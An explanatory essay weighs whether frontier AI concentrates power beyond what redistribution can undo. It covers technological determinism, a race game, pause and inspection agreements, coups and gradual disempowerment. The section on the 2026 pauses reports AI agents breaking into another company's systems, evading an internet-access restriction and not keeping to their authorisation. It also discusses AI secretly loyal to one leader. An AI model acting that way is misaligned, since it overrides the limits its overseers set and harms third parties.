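# Whether advanced AI concentrates power in whoever controls the most capable systems, and whether redistribution can counter it

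## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large computer models that write software, answer questions and carry out research tasks. Writers in economics, philosophy and AI policy disagree about who will have power over whom as these systems take over more paid work. Some expect power to concentrate in whoever controls the most capable systems, and expect taxes, cash payments and gifts of shares to do little to counter it. Others think power will come from ownership, which governments can tax and spread more widely, or that rivals, laws and states will limit any one holder's power.

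The outcomes that worry people vary widely in severity. At the lower end, a company gains some power by writing its own regulation. At the far end, Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a single actor or small group that uses AI to disempower most people severely, in a way nobody can later contest or reverse. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar tail risk (an improbable but extreme outcome) in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

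### A chain of four claims

The pessimistic conclusion is that control of the best AI brings power over everyone else, and that redistribution cannot counter it. It rests on four claims:

1. Developers will build frontier AI, the most capable systems of their day, whoever objects.
2. A developer or state that gets ahead at the frontier stays ahead.
3. Its lead becomes power over other people.
4. Redistributing wealth does not undo that power.

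The argument that advanced AI concentrates power in a way redistribution cannot counter fails under any of four conditions. If objectors can stop development or set terms for it, they already hold much of the power in question. If rivals catch up within months, several holders share power or take turns holding it. If a lasting lead brings only profit, its holder is like a successful drug company, rich but still subject to the law. And if taxing the holder and paying out the proceeds gives the public its power back, redistribution alone can solve the problem.

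The conclusion depends on all four claims being true, so someone who is fairly confident in each should be much less confident in the conclusion. Someone who gives the first claim a 70% chance, and each later one 70% if the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. At 90% each, the result is 66%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how a person can doubt the conclusion and still find the risk alarming. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, takes roughly that position. It ranks the risk among the world's most pressing problems and calls the outcome "far from guaranteed".

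How long a lead has to last depends on how its holder would use it. If AI systems could seize a government in a week, a lead of one month would be enough. If the holder would gain power by slowly accumulating wealth, the lead has to last for years.

The main views part company at different points along the chain:

| View | Developers build it whoever objects | A lead lasts | A lead becomes power over others | Redistributing wealth does not undo it |
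|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power follows capability | Yes | Yes, or long enough to use | Yes | Yes |
| Power follows ownership | Yes | Can accept this | Yes, through the wealth it earns | No |
| Coalitions and institutions keep power divided | In part: states can set terms | Doubtful | No, others resist | Leaves this open |

People who think ownership decides the matter can therefore agree with the pessimists about the race, the winner and the winner's influence, and still expect a good result. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues against that hope. The essay considers a future in which humans are rentiers, living off what they own. Its author doubts that a competitive AI economy would produce this by default, even if people owned the capital at the outset. The essay is about humanity losing out to AI systems rather than most people losing out to a few, but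 the weakness it alleges in property applies to both cases.

### Power, capability, frontier and lead

Power here means the ability to get one's way in matters that others also care about, including against their resistance. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same definition, adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Someone who chooses her own dinner exercises no power in this sense, however much money she can spend on it, because others don't care about the choice.

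De jure power is assigned by law, such as the right to vote, while de facto power comes from what people can actually do, such as strike, revolt or pay for a campaign. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a model in which a reform that shifts de jure power gives those who lose it a reason to invest in de facto power, which can partly or fully offset the reform. One possible result is what they call captured democracy, in which democracy survives but economic institutions still favour an elite. The distinction matters for AI because citizens could keep their votes and still lose power if nobody needed their labour.

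Capability is what an AI system can do, not what its holder is able or allowed to achieve with it. Stead and Hobbs allow for this difference by separating unequal access to AI from unequal advantage drawn from it. A government with a large security service can use a model to repress far more people than a university could, even though the model's capability is the same.

The frontier consists of the most capable systems in existence at a given time, whether or not they have been released. Companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, as 80,000 Hours notes, so a public ranking can miss the frontier.

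A lead is the gap, in time or in performance, between the most capable system and the best system held by anyone else. The same performance gap can represent different amounts of time, depending on how fast the rival improves. A rival three points behind on some test would take three months to reach the leader's current score if it gains twelve points a year, but a full year if it gains three.

### Wealth, and what a government can redistribute

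Wealth is the value of what someone owns, and most of it consists of claims that other people must honour. A share in a company, for example, is an entry in a register. Its owner receives a dividend because the directors send it out and a court would act if they kept it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) observes, in its background paper for that year's economics prize, that some countries define and enforce private property rights for everyone and others do not.

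A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* asks why a very powerful AI that disliked the results of a property system would not remove it, or rebuild it without human property rights. People who produce little can still have their claims honoured, as retired people do today, but retired people vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire under the same rules. Whether claims would survive without that kind of backing is one of the harder questions in the dispute.

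Owning shares in an AI developer, running it, and having access to its best model are also easily confused. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is an example of how they differ. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers. Owning shares in Anthropic is therefore neither required for access nor enough to get it. The people who run the company decide who gets access, regardless of how much of it they own.

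Redistribution can likewise mean handing over income, assets, or control over assets or systems. Suppose a household lived on $60,000 a year in wages until AI took over both adults' jobs.

Suppose first that the government replaces the household's lost income by paying it $60,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. The household can buy what it bought before, but it has nothing to sell or leave to its children, and a later parliament can halve the payment in one budget.

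Suppose instead that the government transfers assets, giving the household $1.2 million of shares in an AI developer. The shares pay 5% a year, again $60,000. The household's spending stays the same, but it can now borrow against the shares or bequeath them, and the government would have to expropriate them to take them back. The household still has almost no say in what the developer does. If the company is worth $1.2 trillion, the household owns one millionth of it, and the shares may carry no votes.

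Growth in the value of the shares would not move the household up the wealth ranking either. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that once AI does all the work, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, every fortune grows at the same rate. If the household's $1.2 million grew to $12 million, a founder's $100 billion would grow to $1 trillion, and the founder would still be about 83,000 times richer.

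Control may bring its holder no income. Control over an asset might be a vote for the developer's board. Control over a system might be a seat on a body that can forbid certain uses of the model, or a guaranteed right to run the best model for one's own purposes. Suppose the developer wants to sell the local police a system that watches every street. A household and its neighbours can refuse if they have control rights, but if they have only a monthly payment or non-voting shares, they can only complain.

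Redistributing assets can also redistribute control. A million such households would own the entire company, and if their shares carried votes and they voted together, they would choose its board. The claim that redistribution cannot undo power is therefore most plausible for income and least plausible for control, because transferring control transfers power. But this doesn't explain why a holder strong enough to refuse the transfer would agree to it.

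### Who holds what at the end of 2026

A few firms, mostly in the United States, hold the frontier systems that the public knows about. TecAdmin's list of releases for November 2026 shows new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days, with Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba in between. None of these models can be downloaded. Customers use them through the developer or its partners, so the developer can cut off their access. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala's report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 main models from the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta in the year to mid-November.

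Which of them leads depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of professional tasks, in a comparison that included new Chinese models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting, leads the ranking firm Artificial Analysis's index, but that the top models tie one setting lower. So Chinese developers were behind at the very top, but no American firm was clearly ahead of the other two.

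Fewer companies control AI hardware than AI models. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. However, these companies operate at different stages of production, and a developer that depends on all of them is not independent.

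Power and wealth were already concentrated before any of this. The baseline figures in the 80,000 Hours profile date from about September 2025:

- Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion.
- Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over two billion live in electoral democracies.
- No country earns more than about a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

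The company figure comes from Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, while GDP counts only value added. Even by this measure, a company would need about forty times Walmart's share to match that of the largest national economy. The profile also estimates that around half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Most people's income, and much of their bargaining power, comes from that half, which AI could redirect to whoever supplies the machines.

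### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare this risk with others. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before they revise. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent such as global democratic collapse.

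Power centralisation ranked fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The experts estimated an 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm from it if governments and companies add no new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimate fell to 11%, and power centralisation was one of only five risks to stay above 10%. Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to choose up to three top concerns, and 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

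The severity figures rest on a smaller group than the headline suggests, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know, and 80 rated this one. Some had nominated themselves for the panel, and people who specialise in a risk tend to worry about it. Saeri and colleagues call the percentages summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and they found especially wide disagreement on risks like this one, which have no historical base rate. The description of safeguards was deliberately brief, so the fall from 18% to 11% averages over whatever policies each expert had in mind.

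The wording is a bigger difficulty for the present question. The definition that the experts saw combined the concentration of "power and resources", unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality into a single risk. One expert justified a severity rating with a fact about wealth: the ten largest companies had reached 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The 18% doesn't show how many raters were thinking of governments and elections, and how many of share prices.

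## The case that frontier AI advances without anyone's consent

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy, and its founders think nobody can prevent that. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. They argue for a strong form of technological determinism, in which physics and economic incentives roughly determine which technologies humanity develops and in what order. If that holds for frontier AI, people who object to it have no power over whether anyone builds it.

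### Inventions with several inventors

The essay's historical evidence starts with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Kelly (2010) quotes an older list of such cases, in which at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. He infers that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

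Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact also converge. Europe and Mexico had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet when Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. They see the same pattern in AI, where the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

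Parallel invention is good evidence that one person's refusal changes little. Suppose ten laboratories could each build some system, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If one laboratory becomes certain to refuse, the chance rises only to about 13%. But a treaty or a shared fright would make the laboratories decide together, and this calculation would no longer apply. We can't infer how that would go from the history of the jet engine, because Whittle and von Ohain both wanted to build one and nobody had asked them to stop.

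Governments have blocked some technologies, so the essay claims only that bans fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". It argues that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet and the controls collapsed.

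Barnett and colleagues think AI fits that description better than anything before it, since machines could in principle do any task. They also doubt that developers could stop at tools that assist workers. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to use it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. A country that refused full automation would quickly fall far behind the rest.

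### Selection by competition

The essay asserts that incentives win in the end but says little about how. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, had proposed a mechanism ten years earlier in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He calls it military–economic adaptationism, and it leaves people free to choose:

1. States, firms and other groups decide which technologies to adopt, and they decide differently because their values and politics differ.
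2. Some of those decisions bring more wealth or military strength than others.
3. Groups that chose the stronger technology outgrow, conquer or buy out the rest, or frighten them into copying it.
4. After enough rounds the stronger technology is everywhere, including in places where most people disliked it.

Refusing to develop a technology therefore changes who leads but doesn't prevent others from building it. If Britain had banned the jet engine in 1937, von Ohain's design would still have flown in Germany in 1939, and Britain would have had no jets of its own.

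The mechanism applies only at some scales. Someone who studies one laboratory over two years will see managers, budgets and accidents determine what it builds, while someone who studies all states over two centuries will see railways and rifles arrive nearly everywhere. Dafoe concludes that historians who stress choice and those who stress technology can both be right, each at their own scale.

Frontier AI only partly resembles natural selection, which works through many contestants and many rounds. The AI contest involves a handful of developers and two leading states, and the period that matters may be a few years. Developers and governments today act mostly out of fear of being outcompeted, though competition has not yet eliminated any of them. That fear can be mistaken, and a rival can act to reduce it.

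In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They also argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, and so how willing leaders are to speed adoption. This supports the claim that fear of rivals pushes frontier AI forward. It also means the pressure varies, so a government that accepts the argument has a reason to try to reduce it.

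### Losing rank without losing comfort

Status is rank relative to others, so a state or person who refuses AI can lose status without losing any comfort. If two states each start with an income of 100, and one adopts AI and grows by 10% a year while the other refuses and grows by 2%, after ten years the adopter has an income of 259 and the refuser 122. The refuser's citizens are 22% better off than at the start, but their state's share of the joint income has fallen from 50% to 32%. If each state spends 3% of its income on its army, the adopter's army now has more than twice the budget of the refuser's.

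People who refuse AI lose out to those who gain from it wherever they compete for something scarce. A woman who refuses AI and keeps her salary can buy as much bread as before, but if everyone else's salary has doubled, they will outbid her for a house.

On this argument, power depends on how one's resources compare with those of others, so growth that raises every fortune at the same rate leaves everyone's rank unchanged. General prosperity therefore would not compensate a state for refusing to develop frontier AI, and states that understand this will not refuse.

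Relative power matters less to people whom others leave alone. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by a writer who also believes that technology largely shapes society, notes that the Amish still exist despite every modern incentive to abandon their way of life. It adds that under feudalism, stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society. US courts and the US army protect the Amish from stronger parties, but a state has no such protector unless it can find an ally.

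States also cannot all rise in rank at once. If two states both refuse AI, neither overtakes the other. The desire for status explains why each would race, but together they gain no status by racing.

### A game with two states

A small game makes this precise. States A and B each choose whether to build frontier AI or hold back. The numbers are invented:

- A state that builds gains 2 from faster growth.
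- If only one state builds, it gains 4 in rank and the other loses 4.
- Each state that builds imposes a cost of 3 on both, because an accident or a loss of control would not stop at the border.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −7, B 3 |
| A builds | A 3, B −7 | A −4, B −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −4 by building and −7 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both build and get −4 each, although both would have preferred the 0 they'd have got if neither had built.

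The gain from growth is *g*, the stake in rank is *s*, and the risk that each builder imposes on both states is *r*. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, when *g* + *s* > *r*. Both would be better off if neither built when 2*r* > *g*. If *g* is 2 and *s* is 4, both conditions hold for any risk between 1 and 6, and the race is a trap. Below 1, both states gain from racing, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues believe, since they call full automation desirable and expect it to bring medical cures and abundance. Above 6, neither state would build even if the other did. Because *s* appears only in the first condition, a larger stake in rank widens the range of risks that trap the two states without adding to what they can gain together.

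The simplest solution is a penalty. If some authority could fine a state more than 3 for building, holding back would become the better choice whatever the other state did. No authority can fine the United States or China, so a real agreement has to rely on inspection and on the threat that the other side will start building again.

Suppose inspectors catch a secret builder with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to catch up. A builder who is caught gets −4 instead of 3, so cheating yields 3 − 7*p* on average. Keeping the agreement yields 0, which is better once *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and each state should be willing to give up as much as 4 for it, since racing would leave it that much worse off.

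States may still race even with good inspectors, because each has to guess what the other will do. At an 80% chance of detection, a state does better to hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly building is below 81%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will be transformative itself creates pressure to move first. In the game, a government that is certain its rival will build abandons an agreement that would otherwise have held. Fisher and Severini also note how badly confident extrapolation can go, citing the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

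A leading state could also try to lower the stakes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it would not exploit a decisive advantage from AI, to give them less reason to start a preventive war. Rivals might need that confidence only until the strategic situation changed. In the game, if both states valued a lead at less than 1 instead of 4, neither would build.

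### How long an agreement could hold

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that time using a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's existing discoveries. At first, 81% of its progress comes from those discoveries, but they run out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that stopped completely.

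During a pause, however, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Neither country's AI improves, but a secret project started later in the pause has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, inspections have to be more likely to catch cheating early, which makes them more expensive. Once inspection costs exceed what either country gains from cooperating, the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

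| Terms of the pause | How long both countries can gain by keeping it |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | It never starts |

Close rivals have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

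Gan acknowledges that these dates come from invented payoffs and an illustrative scenario. The exact figures matter less than the general result that a pause among rivals can be in everyone's interest and still expire, and that the parties can extend it by making inspection cheaper. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is nearly twice the longest period in the table.

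*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have inspectors look mostly for chips. It argues that monitoring is feasible largely because making advanced chips is so complex and centralised. But it concedes that better algorithms could sharply reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. It would therefore also ban some research, though research groups are much harder to find than data centres.

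### What the critics dispute

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users, replies to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He compares Mechanize's essay to the doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved, and objects that the essay excuses people who speed up a harmful technology. He gives two cases in which a single efficient solution did not appear on schedule: the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys but never used it for transport, and the Romans made concrete that later builders couldn't match for nearly two thousand years.

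He also thinks evidence can't refute the essay's claim. The essay first claims that technologies emerge once the conditions are right, then limits this to technologies with a decisive advantage. If a society does without a technology, a determinist can always answer that the technology's advantage wasn't decisive. *No True Scotland*, part of a series on the history of technology, similarly criticises determinists who dismiss counterexamples by saying the society was not a truly technological civilisation. Defining civilisations by their roads, armies and monuments guarantees the finding that they all converged on these things.

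This objection is fair to raise against the essay, but it doesn't defeat Dafoe's version of the argument. Dafoe selects the societies that count by how hard they had to compete, which a historian can judge without knowing which technologies they adopted. A society with no strong neighbours can go for centuries using wheels only on toys.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors backed solar and wind power while both were still uncompetitive, and now they can match fossil fuels on cost. He wants the same for AI that assists people instead of replacing them. He adds that AI itself came early because of choices that made little commercial sense at the time, such as Google publishing the research behind today's language models. These cases show that people can change which technology gets good first. But renewables spread because they became cheap, and nobody had to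 give up electricity. AI that assists people can win the same way only if it is competitive with AI that replaces them, and Drago admits he can't guarantee that it will be.

On the forum LessWrong, Kulveit objects that determinism overlooks how humanity's capacity to act together could grow, and that an intentional civilisation could navigate the possible technologies. Inspection is such a capacity in the adoption game. Two states without it are stuck at −4 but can escape by building it.

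Individuals sometimes matter a great deal too. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. Like most heroic refusals, his decision changed how people used an existing technology but did not remove it.

Delaying full automation can be worthwhile even if it can't be prevented. *Water Above the Ocean* grants that Britain would inevitably lose its empire, then compares how its colonies left. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. A society with ten more years before full automation may use them to decide who will own the machines.

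### When restraint has held

The narrower claim predicts that restraint lasts only where a defector would gain little, or would gain it slowly. The familiar cases mostly fit.

Japanese armies fought with firearms on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. Once the Tokugawa shoguns controlled the country, they licensed the gunmakers and kept production low for more than two hundred years. Nobody inside Japan could profit by breaking the limits, because the shogunate controlled the trade, and no foreign power attacked. In 1853 American steamships arrived with heavy guns, and Japan soon signed treaties it had not wanted. Foreign rivals did eventually gain from Japan's restraint, but only after two centuries.

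President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but defected, secretly expanding its own programme. As far as anyone can tell, it gained little. Both sides already had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to whoever releases them. In the game's terms, little rank was at stake and the builder ran a large risk, so the United States could hold back alone.

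He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and China gained no advantage. Barnett and colleagues respond to the similar case of human cloning by arguing that any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little. The same argument applies to edited embryos.

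Nuclear power fits this account of substitutes. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while China kept building new ones, but this gave China no leverage over Germany. Germany's energy choices did give leverage to Russia, which sold it gas.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to what people expect of AI, and early attempts to stop them went badly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from that history, describes the physicist Leo Szilárd's effort to keep fission research secret as a limited or ambiguous success at best. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of fissionable materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, failed. One lesson in the review is that a proposal which locks in one country's advantage can't look fair to its rivals. A pause that froze AI with American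 companies in front would look unfair to Beijing for the same reason.

Rivals have been better at limiting technologies than at giving them up. Gan points to the limits on strategic nuclear arms that Washington and Moscow agreed to, and to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, both of which had terms the parties could check. Scientists have also held back voluntarily when they weren't sure they could contain what they were making, as they did with recombinant DNA at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

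Great powers did not give up something that promised a large, quick and unique advantage in any of these cases. That supports the pessimists, though the sample is small and hardly anyone has tried giving up such an advantage with serious inspection in place. Governments and investors clearly believe that AI promises this kind of advantage, so they may race even if it doesn't. If it does, these cases give little reason to expect them to hold back.

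### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The adoption game predicts this, because a developer with rivals close behind expects them to build if it stops, so it keeps a promise only if doing so won't let them get ahead.

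Then, from the summer, developers did pause some training. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in training the company's latest models for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company paused all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model had not reliably kept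 to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions cost money, and they show that competition leaves a developer some room to stop. Pessimists can easily explain them, though. Each company stopped when its own systems had broken into someone else's computers or looked likely to, so the risk to the company had risen sharply while the reward had stayed the same. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume, and nobody who objects to frontier AI as such had a vote.

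The pauses were also too short to test what happens when a leader stops. Two weeks is about 4% of the 12 months that Gan's follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. By November OpenAI ranked first on Kan and colleagues' professional tasks, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had not held it back for long.

Some developers want to slow down together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and made the same commitment. Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, but they don't slow it down. The other two steps require rivals to join, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg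 implied within days that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

A slowdown by one country could even backfire. In Gan's model, some domestic rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance worldwide, because they slow the leader late in the process and let a racing follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. So governments' positions matter more than any company's. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The same week, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These measures may help each side judge what the other is doing, but they set no limit on training for inspectors to verify.

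### What would settle the question

The pauses of 2026 show that a single developer can stop for weeks when its own safeguards fail, but they don't show whether all developers would halt. The evidence against the claim that frontier AI advances whoever objects would be stronger if outside objections made a leading developer hold back a profitable model it considered safe, for longer than its lead over the next developer. If a rival released an equivalent system, the delay would have changed only who leads, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts.

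A joint halt would be a much harder test of the pessimists' claim. The United States and China would have to stop large training runs, under inspection, for long enough that a cheat could overtake the other side, which is about a year in Gan's basic case. If both complied, they would show that governments can withhold consent, and the claim would be false in its most important form. If one cheated, gained a lasting advantage and suffered no consequences, the pessimists would have their strongest example since the atomic bomb. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed only to talk.

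## The case that power follows capability, not wealth

Rich and powerful people have always needed others. A general needs soldiers who will march and a factory owner needs workers who will turn up, so both have to stay within what those people will tolerate. The case for expecting AI to concentrate power begins with the loss of that limit. If the AI race continues until someone controls systems that can do most of the work people do now, that person would be very rich or govern a very strong state, and would no longer need other people in the same way.

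### Work that people can refuse to do

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI think tank Forethought, notes in her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she argues that anyone with a project on this scale has to win over many people, which limits how extreme the project can be. With AI systems to do the work, a small group could succeed at something most people would find abhorrent.

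She also makes too strong a claim when she describes labour as a valuable good that nobody can take from the person who has it, since slave owners took it for centuries. But they needed overseers and patrols to do it, and forced labour works better for cutting sugar cane than for designing ships. A state that runs on engineers and nurses has to give them some reason to do their jobs well.

A plan is also harder to keep secret when more people are involved. Suppose an illegal scheme needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, the chance is about 90%.

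Coup plotters have never needed everyone's agreement, however. Hadshar's profile mentions cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, partly because so many officers and officials would refuse to take part. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that automating those people's jobs could remove that obstacle. They worry most about systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and about a small group alone having access to the best systems. An army that kept people in its key posts, or used systems trained to obey the law, would keep much of its protection against coups.

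In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies the same reasoning to repression. Autocrats today can only be as brutal as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and AI would remove that limit. He worries about democracies too, because a tool that needs few operators could bypass the safeguards that stop armies and intelligence services from turning on the public. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

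Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the possible culprits, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments with strong AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He reasons that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He runs an AI company that has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies, so the ranking suits his interests. But Fortune (2026) reports him telling an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

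Most people could also lose their power without anyone breaking the law. In a scenario that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, Americans still vote, but nobody has a job and everyone depends on state payments. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, with help from biased AI systems run by big technology companies. The candidates who offer the best handouts win, and people accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. Redistribution has succeeded in raising incomes, but voters have a say only in how much they receive.

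### Why a government needs its citizens

Rulers who need people also have a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably free. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this accounts for much of how well modern institutions treat people. Citizens influence an economy or a state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without people. Even the cruellest governments relied on them, so those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

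In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so people do most of the producing and buying. Full automation would end their role in production, and they could keep buying only if they got money from somewhere other than work.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose economic power to AI. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through shares or a basic income, but AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards things people don't want or understand. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment, but even relative disempowerment would leave people with little influence.

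The paper also differs from Hadshar on who gains. Firms that let AI make their decisions may beat firms that wait for a manager's approval, until humans direct very little. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, and the firms' owners may lose control along with everyone else.

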